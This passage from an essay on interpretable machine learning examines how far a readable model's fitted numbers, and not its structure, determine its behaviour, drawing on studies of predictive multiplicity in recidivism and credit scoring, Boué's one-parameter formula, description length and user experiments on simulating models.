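An earlier model of how cells respond to growth signals had 48 parameters, fitted to 68 measurements. After fitting, the plausible range for every parameter still spanned more than a factor of 50, yet the model made precise predictions about new interventions, and experiments confirmed some of them. A companion paper, *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues, 2007), says that biologists focus on structure and generally have little interest in the parameter values themselves.

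But sloppiness makes exact values unimportant only when the parameters are fitted together, so that an error in one makes up for an error in another. Gutenkunst and colleagues found that when researchers measure the parameters separately, a single imprecise value often ruins the predictions, because changing one parameter alone usually moves the model partly in a stiff direction. By the same reasoning, editing one number in a readable model by hand may noticeably change its behavior, even if refitting all the numbers would barely change it.

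### From correlations to people

Most of this evidence concerns averages. Remus and Jenicke objected in 1978 that correlation ignores how serious particular mistakes are. Dawes replied that most such decisions involve picking the best few from a list, and that correlation suits them because it reflects ranks well.

We can test his reply with the two scores that correlate at 0.98. Suppose both are normally distributed and standardized, and an office flags the top 5% on whichever score it uses. The cut-off is then 1.645. For people who get s on the first score, the second score is normally distributed around 0.98s with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.98²) = 0.199. Their chance of not being flagged on the second score is the chance that it falls below 1.645.

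| First score | Expected second score | Chance that the second score misses them |
|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 1.61 | 57% |
| 1.8 | 1.76 | 27% |
| 2.0 | 1.96 | 6% |
| 2.2 | 2.16 | 0.5% |

Averaging over everyone above the cut-off gives

$$\frac{1}{0.05}\int_{1.645}^{\infty} \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645-0.98\,s}{0.199}\right)\varphi(s)\,ds \;\approx\; 0.164$$

where φ is the normal density and Φ the chance of falling below a given value. About one in six of the people flagged by one score escape the other. Among 10,000 people each score flags 500, of whom 418 are on both lists and 82 are on only one. The two scores agree about 98.4% of the population, but most of that agreement concerns people whom neither would ever flag.

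Dawes also illustrates how little weights matter by noting that X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated. But at that correlation, about half of the people in the top 5% on one score are missing from the top 5% on the other.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

The calculation compares two invented scores. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measured how far real models can disagree while being almost equally accurate. They start with a baseline model h₀, the most accurate of its kind, and collect every model whose error rate is at most ε higher. Many researchers call such a collection a Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of a crime. Marx and colleagues then define two measures:

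$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{h}\, \mathbb{1}[h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)], \qquad \text{discrepancy} = \max_{h}\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)]$$

Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one rival model. Discrepancy is the largest share whose predictions would change under any single rival. In one toy example, four models each misclassify a different 25 of 100 people. Any two models give different predictions for 50 people, so discrepancy is 50%. Ambiguity is 100% because no one gets the same prediction from all four.

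To measure ambiguity, they find the most accurate linear model that contradicts the baseline's prediction for each person, then count how many of these models fall within the tolerance. On COMPAS data covering 5,380 people and 18 yes-or-no inputs, the baseline misclassified 32.7% of the training cases. With a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. Across eight datasets on reoffending and missed court dates, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. It also differed by race. In data on violent reoffending, 72.9% of African-American defendants could get conflicting predictions, compared with 37.2% of white defendants.

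Each of these models is a weighted sum short enough to print on a page. In the COMPAS baseline, a misdemeanor charge lowers the score about one-eightieth as much as being female does. In the rival that changes 17% of predictions, the two count about equally. Another rival adds 10.3 points for being 25 or younger, where the baseline adds 0.5, yet it has the same error rate and makes almost identical predictions. A reader could not tell from the coefficients which of the two rivals would change the predictions for many people.

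A less thorough search understates the ambiguity. Marx and colleagues found an ambiguity of only 10% when they fitted 1,100 ordinary logistic regressions with different settings. A tie-breaking rule does not necessarily single out one model. When they looked for near-optimal models with the smallest gap in accuracy between racial groups, 102 were still almost tied.

Competing models can disagree more when the outcome is harder to predict. Two yes-or-no models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong, so discrepancy cannot exceed twice the baseline's error rate plus ε. That limit is 4% plus ε for a baseline that is wrong 2% of the time, and two-thirds plus ε for one that is wrong a third of the time. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends both measures to risk estimates by counting the people whose estimated risk changes by more than a chosen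 amount.

### Curves, trees and scorecards

Additive models have the same problem, and it is visible in their curves. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) fitted additive models to ten datasets with several algorithms. The four best algorithms differed by less than 0.2 percentage points in average AUC. But on the COMPAS data, the curve for race was almost flat in one model and steep in another. Length of stay had no effect in one model, while in another, risk rose strongly with it. Someone who read only one of these models would get a confident and possibly wrong answer about racial bias.

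The differences come from how the algorithms fit data. Some use as few inputs as possible, so they may leave race out and pick up its effect through other inputs. Others fit only smooth curves, which miss sudden jumps, as they did in the pneumonia data. Tree-based methods can add jumps that aren't real. When Chang and colleagues generated artificial data from a smooth blood-pressure curve, the tree-based models still showed a jump at 225. This is another reason to check such jumps against treatment records, as Lengerich and colleagues did.

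Predictions for small groups can also get worse even when overall accuracy barely changes. In the COMPAS data, switching to an algorithm that used fewer inputs raised the prediction loss by 0.5% overall but by 6.5% for Asian defendants. There were only 31 of them, so the 6.5% figure is rough. In census data on income, the increase was 5% overall and 19% for the smallest racial group.

Researchers can now list every near-optimal decision tree, and *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) produces them from best to worst. Earlier methods usually allowed only a few thresholds per input, three in one case, because the number of possible trees is enormous. Heile and colleagues removed that restriction. As they allowed more thresholds on eight datasets, they found more near-optimal trees, which sometimes used new inputs, and more people who got conflicting predictions. The important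 inputs usually appeared early, while the number of conflicting predictions took longer to level off. Restricting the thresholds in advance therefore understates how much near-optimal trees disagree.

The best evidence that the exact numbers seldom matter comes from work on scorecards. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) describes how to search the near-optimal scorecards for fairer or shorter ones without listing them all. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, adapted the method to RisCanvi, a tool Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to estimate the risk of reoffending. They built 78 scorecards with almost equal accuracy and similar error rates across groups, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019.

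The points differed widely from card to card, but two cards picked at random agreed on 91% of people. If two cards were each right 65% of the time and made their mistakes independently, they would agree on only 54%, so these cards mostly made the same mistakes. All 78 cards gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of people, and the disagreements were concentrated among people close to the decision cut-off.

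Several of Singh and Castillo's choices kept the disagreement low. They allowed no negative points, so every input had the same direction on all the cards, a condition that Dawes and Wainer also needed. They kept only cards with small gaps between groups. They also sampled the near-optimal cards, whereas Marx and colleagues searched for the competing model most likely to give different predictions. The 30% of people with conflicting predictions is therefore a minimum.

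### Does the evidence favor either model?

Defenders of the view can accept all these figures. They say that where two equally accurate models disagree, the data do not favor either one, so choosing between them is not a mistake. This follows for yes-or-no predictions because exactly one model is right whenever the two disagree about a person. If they make the same number of errors overall, each must be right in half of the disagreements. Even the competing COMPAS model that changed 17% of predictions and was slightly less accurate than the baseline was right in about 47% of the cases where they differed.

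Dawes would add that the uncertainty is in the outcomes themselves. A dean once dismissed his formula for student admissions because it correlated with later ratings at only 0.4. Dawes replied that nobody had shown the rest of the variation in ratings could be predicted. On this view, a person near the cut-off is a borderline case, and better numbers in the formula would not make the case clearer.

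The reply is adequate for the office, which will make about as many mistakes whichever model it picks, but less so for the people whose predictions change. A model that is right in half of the disagreements overall can still be right much less often for one group, as the results for small groups suggest. And if the data are not enough to settle someone's case, the decision depends on which of the tied models the office happened to choose.

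Singh and Castillo therefore propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 cards produces, on the principle that doubt should favor the accused. In effect, this raises the cut-off for people near it. Compared with scorecards fitted for accuracy alone, the rule lowered the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labeled as risks from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders it missed from 17% to 31%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for the two groups, stayed at about 70%.

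The reply also applies only to numbers that fit the data equally well. Measuring accuracy can show that two sets of coefficients perform equally well, but it cannot determine where to put a decision cut-off or how to define the target.

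## The case that the numbers hold most of the behavior

A rule can have a single constant and still reproduce any data at all, provided that the constant contains the data. Take the rule "for case k, output the k-th pair of decimal digits of c":

$$\text{output}_k = \lfloor 100^k c \rfloor \bmod 100$$

With c = 0.417305 the rule outputs 41, 73 and 05. With c = 0.982260 it outputs 98, 22 and 60. Anyone can work through the rule by hand, so it passes Lipton's strictest test of transparency. But a reader who doesn't know c can predict only that each output will be a whole number from 0 to 99, because the constant determines everything else about the rule's behavior.

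### One smooth formula for any data

The digit rule looks contrived, because it picks out digits openly. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, gives a formula that does the same job and could pass for physics:

$$f_\alpha(x) = \sin^2\left(2^{x\tau} \arcsin\sqrt{\alpha}\right)$$

Here x is the index of the data point (0, 1, 2 and so on), τ is the number of binary digits used for each point, and α is the only constant that depends on the data. By choosing α, Boué made the formula reproduce animal shapes, small color pictures of 3,072 values each, and a recording of a man saying "Hello world".

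Steven Piantadosi had published a similar result in 2018. *A One Parameter Equation That Can Exactly Fit Any Scatter Plot* (2018), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, traces the idea to chaos theory, in which tiny changes to a starting value soon lead to entirely different outcomes. Varying the formula's constant therefore produces so many patterns that some value matches any given scatter plot.

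Suppose the data are 0.41, 0.73 and 0.05, and τ is 8. The encoding has four steps:

1. For each value v, find the angle whose squared sine is v, as a fraction of a full turn. This is arcsin(√v)/2π, which gives 0.1106, 0.1630 and 0.0359.
2. Write each fraction with eight binary digits and drop the rest: 00011100, 00101001 and 00001001.
3. Join the blocks into one binary fraction, 0.000111000010100100001001. In decimal notation this is 0.110001147.
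4. Turn that angle back into a value: α = sin²(2π × 0.110001147) = 0.40631642.

Evaluating the formula at x = 0, 1 and 2 decodes the data. At x = 0 the result is α, which is close to 0.41 because the first block dominates the angle. At x = 1 the formula doubles the angle eight times. Each doubling moves the binary digits one place to the left, so the first block ends up in front of the binary point, where it represents whole turns. Whole turns don't change a sine, so the second block now determines the result. At x = 2 the formula doubles the angle another eight times, and the third block determines the result.

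| x | Value to encode | Binary block | Output with α = 0.40631642 | Output with α = 0.4063 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 00011100 | 0.406 | 0.406 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 00101001 | 0.715 | 0.711 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 00001001 | 0.048 | 0.589 |

Boué proves that the error is always below π/2^(τ−1), which is 0.025 here, and increasing τ can make it arbitrarily small. Rounding α to four digits barely changes the first two values but changes the third from 0.05 to 0.589. The digit rule fails in the same way, since 0.4173 gives 41, 73 and 00. With fifty data points, rounding to four digits would preserve only the first one or two.

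### What the formula proves

Symbolic regression software has to trade accuracy against simplicity. Desmond (2025) explains in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* that most programs measure simplicity by counting features such as the operators, variables and constants in a formula. By that measure Boué's formula would beat almost any competitor, since it has about ten symbols and fits everything. A short formula with few constants is therefore not necessarily a simple model.

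The formula doesn't prove that the models in use at banks and hospitals are like this. Boué points out that α is a copy of the data in another notation, not something learned from them, so nobody should expect it to predict anything new. When he encoded 95 daily values of the S&P 500 share index in a constant of about 230 decimal digits, the formula's outputs were random from the 96th day on. Anyone who tested such a model on new cases would notice at once. Ordinary software also could not store the constant, because a standard floating-point number holds 53 binary digits, enough for six values at eight binary digits each.

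### Counting digits instead of constants

The usual reply to one-constant formulas is to count digits. Under the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one that allows someone to transmit the data in the fewest units of information. Desmond writes the total as

$$L(D) = L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

where L(H) is the length of the message that describes the model and L(D | H) is the length of the corrections that turn its predictions into the actual data. A formula with k symbols, drawn from a list of n different ones, costs k log n, and its constants cost extra. *Thinking about the brain* gives the rule for constants: estimate how accurately each one is known, and count the binary digits needed to write it to that accuracy. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (2022) notes that this penalizes constants that fit well only when finely tuned.

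Boué's constant α needs about n·τ binary digits to encode n samples at τ digits each. Fifty samples at eight binary digits each take 400 binary digits, or 120 decimal digits, and a thousand samples take 2,400 decimal digits. *spfit*, a software package that applies the formula, fits a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide with one constant of almost 1,700 digits. Transmitting α therefore takes as much information as transmitting the data, and the formula must be sent too. The encoding also wastes some space, since the angles never exceed a quarter turn and all three blocks in the example therefore begin with 00.

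One of Desmond's own examples makes a good contrast. An exhaustive search through short formulas, run on 100,000 data points, found

$$y = \theta_1\,\theta_0^{\,x^2}, \qquad \theta_0 = 0.6065, \quad \theta_1 = 0.3989$$

Desmond recognized these constants as 1/√e and 1/√(2π), which make the formula the standard bell curve. With the exact values, the error fell to zero within the computer's precision. Two four-digit constants had already come close to reproducing 100,000 points, whereas Boué's formula needs 120 digits for 50 points. Even so, the shape of the curve depends on the value of θ₀. The curve is a bell when θ₀ is below 1 and rises without limit on both sides when θ₀ is above 1.

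Counting digits doesn't remove every arbitrary choice. Desmond notes that tan(x) has a shorter description if "tan" is a permitted operator than if it must be written as sin(x)/cos(x). *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* instead counts how many distinguishable patterns a model can produce. For ordinary statistical models, the two approaches give similar measures of complexity. Data from n cases determine a parameter only to within an error proportional to 1/√n, so each parameter takes roughly ½ log₂ n binary digits to state. With 10,000 cases, that is 6.6 binary digits, or about two decimal digits.

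A practical check is to round a model's fitted numbers to two or three significant digits and run it again on known cases. If the predictions hardly change, the numbers summarize the data. If the predictions get much worse, some number may be storing individual cases, and someone should find out why. Worse predictions don't prove this, since rounding each number separately can also ruin the predictions of a sloppy model.

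### Many thresholds on the same inputs

The numbers in ordinary readable models are short, but there can be a great many of them. In *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, Krishnamoorthy (2026) counted the conditions a reviewer would have to read to check a whole model. One of the models was an explainable boosting machine, a common kind of additive model whose structure can be described in a sentence. It contained over 12,000 conditions on a breast cancer dataset with 30 inputs, and 145,155 on brain recordings with 178 inputs. Tracing one prediction took only about 29 conditions on average across twelve datasets, so a person can check a single decision even when the whole model is too large to check.

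Rule-based models pose a different difficulty because several rules can test the same input at different thresholds. Krishnamoorthy examined three methods. RuleFit takes rules from a collection of trees and gives each rule a coefficient, FIGS adds the outputs of several small trees, and SIRUS averages the outputs of rules that recur across many trees. Each pair below comes from a single fitted model.

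| Method and data | Narrower condition | Effect | Wider condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleFit, crab species | index ≤ 23.5 and frontal lobe ≤ 17.1 | −0.87 | index ≤ 24.5 and frontal lobe ≤ 18.05 | −0.11 |
| FIGS, hepatitis | bilirubin ≤ 13.5 and albumin ≤ 28.5 | +0.192 | bilirubin ≤ 16.5 and albumin ≤ 28.5 | −0.022 |
| SIRUS, appendicitis | seventh input < 0.1986 | +0.499 | seventh input < 0.2778 | +0.412 |
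| SIRUS, recovery after surgery | blood pressure stability < 1 | −0.091 | blood pressure stability < 2 | +0.048 |

For SIRUS, the effect is the difference between a rule's two outputs before averaging.

For a crab with an index of 23 and a frontal lobe measuring 17, both RuleFit conditions hold and together contribute −0.98 to the score. If the lobe measures 18, only the wider condition holds and the contribution is −0.11. These two rules change the score at two different lobe sizes, and the rest of the model, which has seven rules on these two inputs, adds more. In the surgery model, even the direction of the effect changes. Compared with patients at the highest level of blood pressure stability, the two rules raise the score for those at the middle level and lower it for those at the lowest.

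Rules can also partly offset each other. Two other RuleFit rules, which add body depth as a third condition, each cover 38 crabs in the training data and share 36 of them. One has a coefficient of −1.23 and the other +0.17, so neither alone determines the model's prediction for those 36. In the five RuleFit models that Krishnamoorthy fitted, an average of 7 to 19 rules applied to each new case, and as many as 35 applied to one crab.

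None of this is a mathematical error, as Krishnamoorthy says, and part of it is easy to fix. Nested rules that test only one input, like the two appendicitis rules, add up to a step function that anyone can plot. With two or three inputs per rule, the overlapping regions are harder to draw. Reading the structure does have one advantage here, which is that it shows "index" is an input. In this old dataset, "index" is just a specimen's number within its group, and a reader would object to using it whatever its thresholds.

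Krishnamoorthy's solution allows each input in at most one tree and then fits all the coefficients together. Across the twelve datasets, the models averaged 72 conditions, against 78 for RuleFit and 1,773 for XGBoost, which combines hundreds of trees. Their average AUC was 0.830, compared with 0.831 for RuleFit, 0.838 for XGBoost and 0.853 for the additive model. But inputs could still recur in terms outside the trees, and forbidding that lowered AUC by another 0.018. Nobody has tested whether people find these models easier to check. Overlap can also occur inside a single tree, when a test repeats what an earlier test on the same path already determined.

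### Thresholds that no longer mean what they seem to

A threshold is readable only if the reader knows what the input measures. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) separates the readability of a model from that of its variables. Using records of people who were unemployed in Switzerland in 2003, the researchers studied policy trees, which assign people to programs instead of predicting outcomes. The trees used age, past earnings and whether a person had a degree.

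The researchers wanted assignments that didn't depend on gender or nationality. Leaving out those two variables was not enough, because earnings and degrees also differ by gender and nationality. They therefore replaced each person's earnings and degree values with ranks from 0 to 1 within that person's gender and nationality group. A threshold of 0.33 on earnings then separates roughly the lowest-earning third of Swiss women from other Swiss women, and does the same within each of the other three groups. The tree is as short as before, but a caseworker can't apply it from a pay slip alone, because the rank depends on what others in the group earn.

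Bearth and colleagues made the tree usable by converting every threshold back into the original units, separately for each group. If people at ranks 0.32 and 0.35 in a group have values of 1.5 and 3, a threshold of 0.33 becomes 2. When many people share the same value, the converted threshold may fall in the middle of them. The tree then randomly sends a fixed share of them, say 80%, one way and the rest the other.

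The converted tree first splits people by gender and nationality, then applies different thresholds to each group. The age thresholds are similar, but those for earnings and degrees differ considerably, most of all between Swiss men and foreign women. The short tree had used one number in place of four different ones and did not show how far apart they were.

The adjustment had almost no effect on the average result. With or without it, the tree led to a predicted 17.88 months of work over the following 31, compared with 17.87 if everyone had been sent to a computer course. But the association between group and program, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.27 to 0.08. Of 11,860 people, 577 were in clusters that lost predicted months of work on average, and 595 were in clusters that gained. The 185 people in the worst-affected cluster lost about two months each. Someone who compared only the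 averages would conclude that the thresholds didn't matter.

### Coefficients that explain part of the decisions

Some models combine a readable formula with a neural network. Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *FINDR*, built one for credit risk:

$$\eta = \underbrace{\beta_0 + x^\top\beta}_{\eta^{\text{str}}} + \underbrace{d_\theta(z)}_{\text{neural network}}$$

Here η is the log odds that a borrower will default. The β's are ordinary coefficients, which a person can read as in logistic regression. Without further constraints, the network could absorb some of the linear effects and make the coefficients arbitrary. The researchers therefore remove from the network's internal features everything that a weighted sum of the inputs could reproduce. The coefficients are then well defined, but they may still describe only a small part of what the model does. Three measures show how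 much:

- The *explained variability ratio* is the variance of the readable part divided by the variance of the whole score.
- The *decision disagreement rate* is the share of people for whom the readable part alone would lead to a different decision.
- The *counterfactual sign error rate* concerns one input at a time. It is the share of people whose full risk score falls when that input moves in the direction that its coefficient marks as riskier.

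The researchers tested the model on eight credit datasets, four of which appear here.

| Dataset | Share who default | Explained variability | Decision disagreement | Sign errors, worst input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Loan | 26% | 0.98 | 0.5% | 5% |
| Taiwan Credit Default | 22% | 0.53 | 8.4% | 47% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 7% | 0.40 | 3.4% | 22% |
| UK Credit | 4% | 0.75 | 0.0% | 43% |

For the Thomas Loan dataset and several others, reading the coefficients is nearly as good as reading the whole model. For the Taiwan dataset, however, the coefficients account for only about half of the variation in scores. About 500 of the 6,000 test clients would get a different decision from the readable part alone, and the sign of one input's coefficient gives the wrong direction of effect for nearly half of the clients. The lender couldn't drop the network without losing performance, because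 AUC was 0.774 with it and 0.722 for plain logistic regression.

The low disagreement rates depend on the decision cut-off. Medina-Olivares and colleagues count a decision as changed only if the predicted risk of default crosses 50%. Where 4% of borrowers default, hardly any have a predicted risk near that level, so a disagreement rate of zero is little evidence that the coefficients suffice. A lender who refused applicants at a predicted risk of 10% might find much more disagreement.

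This is evidence against relying on the readable part of a mixed model, but not against models that are readable throughout. However, a person can't tell from a list of coefficients whether anything else contributes to the score.

### What can matter and what does

In its strongest form, the view is that a model's structure shows people which inputs can affect the output, but they need the numbers to tell which inputs do. In the loan tree, income can affect the decision because the tree tests it. If the income threshold is set to zero, income no longer affects any applicant, even though the tree still tests it. The same applies to a program whose constants an optimizer has refitted.

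Numbers can even make up for a difference in inputs. On the breast cancer data, Krishnamoorthy removed one input and retrained the model. One rule in the original model required "radius error" to be at most 0.596. A rule in the new model instead required "area error" to be at most 44.13, with all other conditions the same, and the two rules selected exactly the same patients.

We can count how much the structure leaves to the numbers, in the spirit of the tutorial on description length. Ten applicants can receive 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of loans and refusals. A version of the digit rule that outputs one yes-or-no digit per applicant can produce all of them, so its structure excludes none of them. For the ten applicants in the earlier example, the loan tree can produce only 43 patterns across all values of its two thresholds. For instance, it can't refuse applicant 8 and grant a loan to applicant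 7, who earns less and owes more.

By this count, the structure of the loan tree determines most of the behavior, since it excludes 981 of the 1,024 patterns. The excluded share grows with the number of applicants. For 10,000 people, two thresholds can produce at most about 50 million of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns. But the 43 patterns that remain for ten applicants include granting all ten loans and refusing all ten. The structure therefore limits which decisions can occur together, but either decision is still possible for each applicant.

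## Do readers see what the numbers do? Evidence from user studies

Printing a model's numbers helps only if readers can work out what the numbers do and notice when one is wrong. Rudin assumes that defendants and lawyers can do this, and the doctors who recognized the asthma error did. But we can't tell from a few successes how often readers succeed. Since at least 2011, researchers have tried to measure this by showing models to groups of people, most of them laypeople, and testing what they understood.

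### Apartment prices, with and without the coefficients

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people and registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. They recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and asked them to estimate what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for. Most participants had the help of a model. The simpler of the two models was this one, in dollars:

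```
price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000
```

The other model kept these three numbers and added coefficients for six more inputs, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance from the subway. The models explained 82% of the variance in prices. For the ordinary apartments in the experiment, both gave the same price when rounded to the nearest $100,000. Some participants saw the coefficients, while others saw only the inputs and the predicted price. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, so any difference in behavior had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

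The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. Participants practiced on ten apartments, learning the actual prices, and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the sale price themselves. The table shows the average distances, in thousands of dollars, for the ten of the new apartments that were ordinary.

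| Model | Guess to model's price | Own estimate to model's price | Own estimate to actual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, visible coefficients | 132 | 155 | 233 |
| Eight inputs, visible coefficients | 261 | 164 | 248 |
| Two inputs, hidden coefficients | 206 | 144 | 232 |
| Eight inputs, hidden coefficients | 239 | 151 | 234 |
| No model | – | – | 331 |

Seeing the model's coefficients helped people predict its output only when there were two. People who saw all eight guessed worse than people who saw none. Even the best group was off by 132,000 dollars on average, although anyone could have found the exact answer with a calculator. Many participants must have been estimating rather than calculating.

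Being able to simulate the model did not make people follow it more closely. All four groups gave estimates about 150,000 dollars away from the model's price, and the people who saw coefficients strayed slightly further than the others, by about 12,000 dollars. They would all have done better to copy the model, since the two-input formula was off by only about 178,000 dollars on average for these ten apartments, according to figures in a 2018 preprint by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues.

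The last two apartments tested whether people would catch a mistake. The researchers had noticed that the formula's 350,000 dollars per bathroom was high, so they invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula values it at 1,516,000 dollars, which they were confident was far too high. They expected people who saw the coefficients to be better at correcting this price. Instead, those people stayed closer to it than people who saw a black box. Seeing the coefficients accounted for only about 1% of the variation among people in how far they moved from the model's price. Results for the other apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, were mixed.

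A second experiment, with 750 new participants, divided all the prices by ten in case New York prices had confused people. As before, people simulated the two-input formula best when they could see it, but they didn't follow it more closely when they saw it, and those who saw coefficients were worse at correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment. This time, whether people could see the coefficients accounted for about 3% of the variation.

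In the third experiment, about 1,000 people estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they saw any model. They then saw the model's predictions and could revise their estimates. If u₁ is the first estimate, m the model's price and u₂ the revised estimate, then

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Someone who starts at 1.0 million, sees a prediction of 1.5 million and moves to 1.2 million gives the advice a weight of 0.4. By this measure too, people followed the visible two-input formula no more closely than the eight-input black box. Telling them the predictions came from a human expert made no difference either. But people who saw coefficients were now as good as the others at correcting the unusual prices.

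### Why visible coefficients made mistakes harder to catch

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two causes. One was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, participants gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who could see the formula had guessed a high price for the three-bathroom apartment because the formula gives one. Those with a black box had wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so their guesses were lower and closer to a sensible price. The other suspected cause was information overload. People may have been too busy with the coefficients to notice how odd the apartment was.

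The fourth experiment had 800 participants and used only the two-input formula. It left out the guessing step, which removed the first cause. For half the participants, the researchers put a red message next to each odd apartment, pointing out its unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to take it into account. The researchers also added a second invented apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The table gives the average estimates in millions of dollars.

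| Apartment | Model's price | Visible, no message | Hidden, no message | Visible, message | Hidden, message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three bathrooms, 726 sq ft | 1.5 | 1.43 | 1.32 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| Three bathrooms, 350 sq ft | 1.1 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

Without the message, people who saw the coefficients took about 70,000 dollars off the model's price for each apartment, and people with a black-box model took off about 180,000. The difference is roughly a third of a standard deviation, which means that a random person who saw the coefficients would give a higher price than a random person from the other group about 60% of the time. With the message, the difference disappeared for the first apartment and fell to 50,000 dollars for the second, which is small enough to be due to chance.

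The results fit the overload explanation, but the experiments did not record where people looked or what they were thinking. People may also have believed the coefficient they were shown. The instructions for the two-input formula said that "each bathroom is worth \$350,000", which sounds like a fact about apartments rather than a fitted coefficient. In a pilot for the third experiment, people estimated the prices of new apartments before seeing the model's predictions. Those who had seen the formula on earlier apartments gave estimates closer to the model's, apparently because they had adopted its coefficients. Someone who believes that a bathroom is worth \$350,000 has no reason to object to a high price for an apartment with three. If persuasion was the cause, a shorter or tidier display would not help.

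Showing the message also requires somebody to know in advance which cases are unusual, and identifying them is the hardest part of the task. The researchers suggest training a second model to detect such cases, asking people for their own estimate first, and hiding the coefficients until someone asks for them.

### Working through a model by hand

The housing study measured how far people's guesses were from a price. A study of yes-or-no models comes closer to Lipton's definition of simulatability, which requires a reader to work through the whole calculation. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave 1,000 people a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. For each model, participants worked out the answer for one set of inputs, then said what it would be if one input changed slightly. The researchers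 analyzed answers from the 930 people who solved a simple addition and said they had tried their best.

The inputs had names like a and b and came from artificial data, so participants couldn't use knowledge of the subject. For the regression and the network, they filled in a worksheet that told them what to multiply and add. Half of the correct answers were "yes", and the small change reversed the answer half the time. Someone guessing would therefore be right 50% of the time on each task and 25% of the time on both.

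| Model | Answer for the first inputs | Answer after a change | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The ranking is what supporters of readable models would expect, but the accuracies are low. If some people knew the answer and the rest tossed a coin, an accuracy of 77% would mean that 54% knew the answer, and 64% would mean that only 27% did. On the first task, people did hardly better with the worksheet for logistic regression, the method behind many scorecards, than with the one for the neural network, and the difference could be chance. Scorecards with small whole-number points should be easier to use than the worksheet's decimal coefficients, such as −0.09 and −0.26, but Slack and colleagues didn't test them.

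The researchers also counted the operations a computer needs to run each model. Each level of a tree takes three: fetching an input, checking whether the path has ended, and comparing the input with a threshold. In their example tree, a case that stops at depth five takes 17 operations and one that stops at depth ten takes 32. People took longer as the count rose, on each task and on the two combined. Accuracy clearly fell with the count only for trees, perhaps because the counts for the other two kinds of model varied less. Some participants spent more than half an hour on a network. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, and the researchers suggest that people may struggle with anything above about 100 operations.

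The number of levels in a tree is part of its structure, but its thresholds determine how far down a given case travels. One tree can therefore be easier to follow than another for the same case, even if both have the same structure. Slack and colleagues describe six experiments, with 150 people each, in which Lage and colleagues also found that more complicated sets of rules slowed people down but didn't make them significantly less accurate.

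The second task is close to asking what happens when a threshold moves. In the loan tree, an applicant with an income of 1,750 fails the test at 1,800, but would pass with 50 more in income or if the lender lowered the threshold by 50. Both changes have the same effect on that applicant, so we might expect about three-quarters of people to predict the effect of moving a threshold in a small tree correctly. But moving a threshold affects everyone whose income is between the old value and the new one, and no participant had to think about a whole population.

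How the same logic is laid out also matters. In 2011, Huysmans and colleagues tested 51 non-experts with decision tables, trees and rules. According to Rizzi, Comuzzi and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring*, participants were significantly better at classifying cases by following the model when it was a table. A possible reason is that a table can put all the thresholds for one input side by side, whereas a tree may scatter them across its branches. People don't necessarily prefer the format that suits them best. In another 2011 study, mentioned by Slack and colleagues, people rated trees as easier to understand than rules, but those ratings don't show how well they understood either.

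Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Simulatable Machine Learning*, compared formats for presenting models that choose actions rather than make predictions. A person first describes in ordinary language how a simulated taxi or car should behave. A neural network turns the description into a decision tree, and a learning algorithm then improves the tree by adjusting the weights and comparison values in its tests. The person gets the improved rules back as a tree, as text or as a program. The user study supported offering both text and trees, and the researchers concluded that designers should adapt the format to the person. People have a particular reason to look at the numbers here, because an algorithm may have changed the ones they had in mind. But the experiment compared formats, not versions of a rule with different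 numbers.

### What readers wrongly infer

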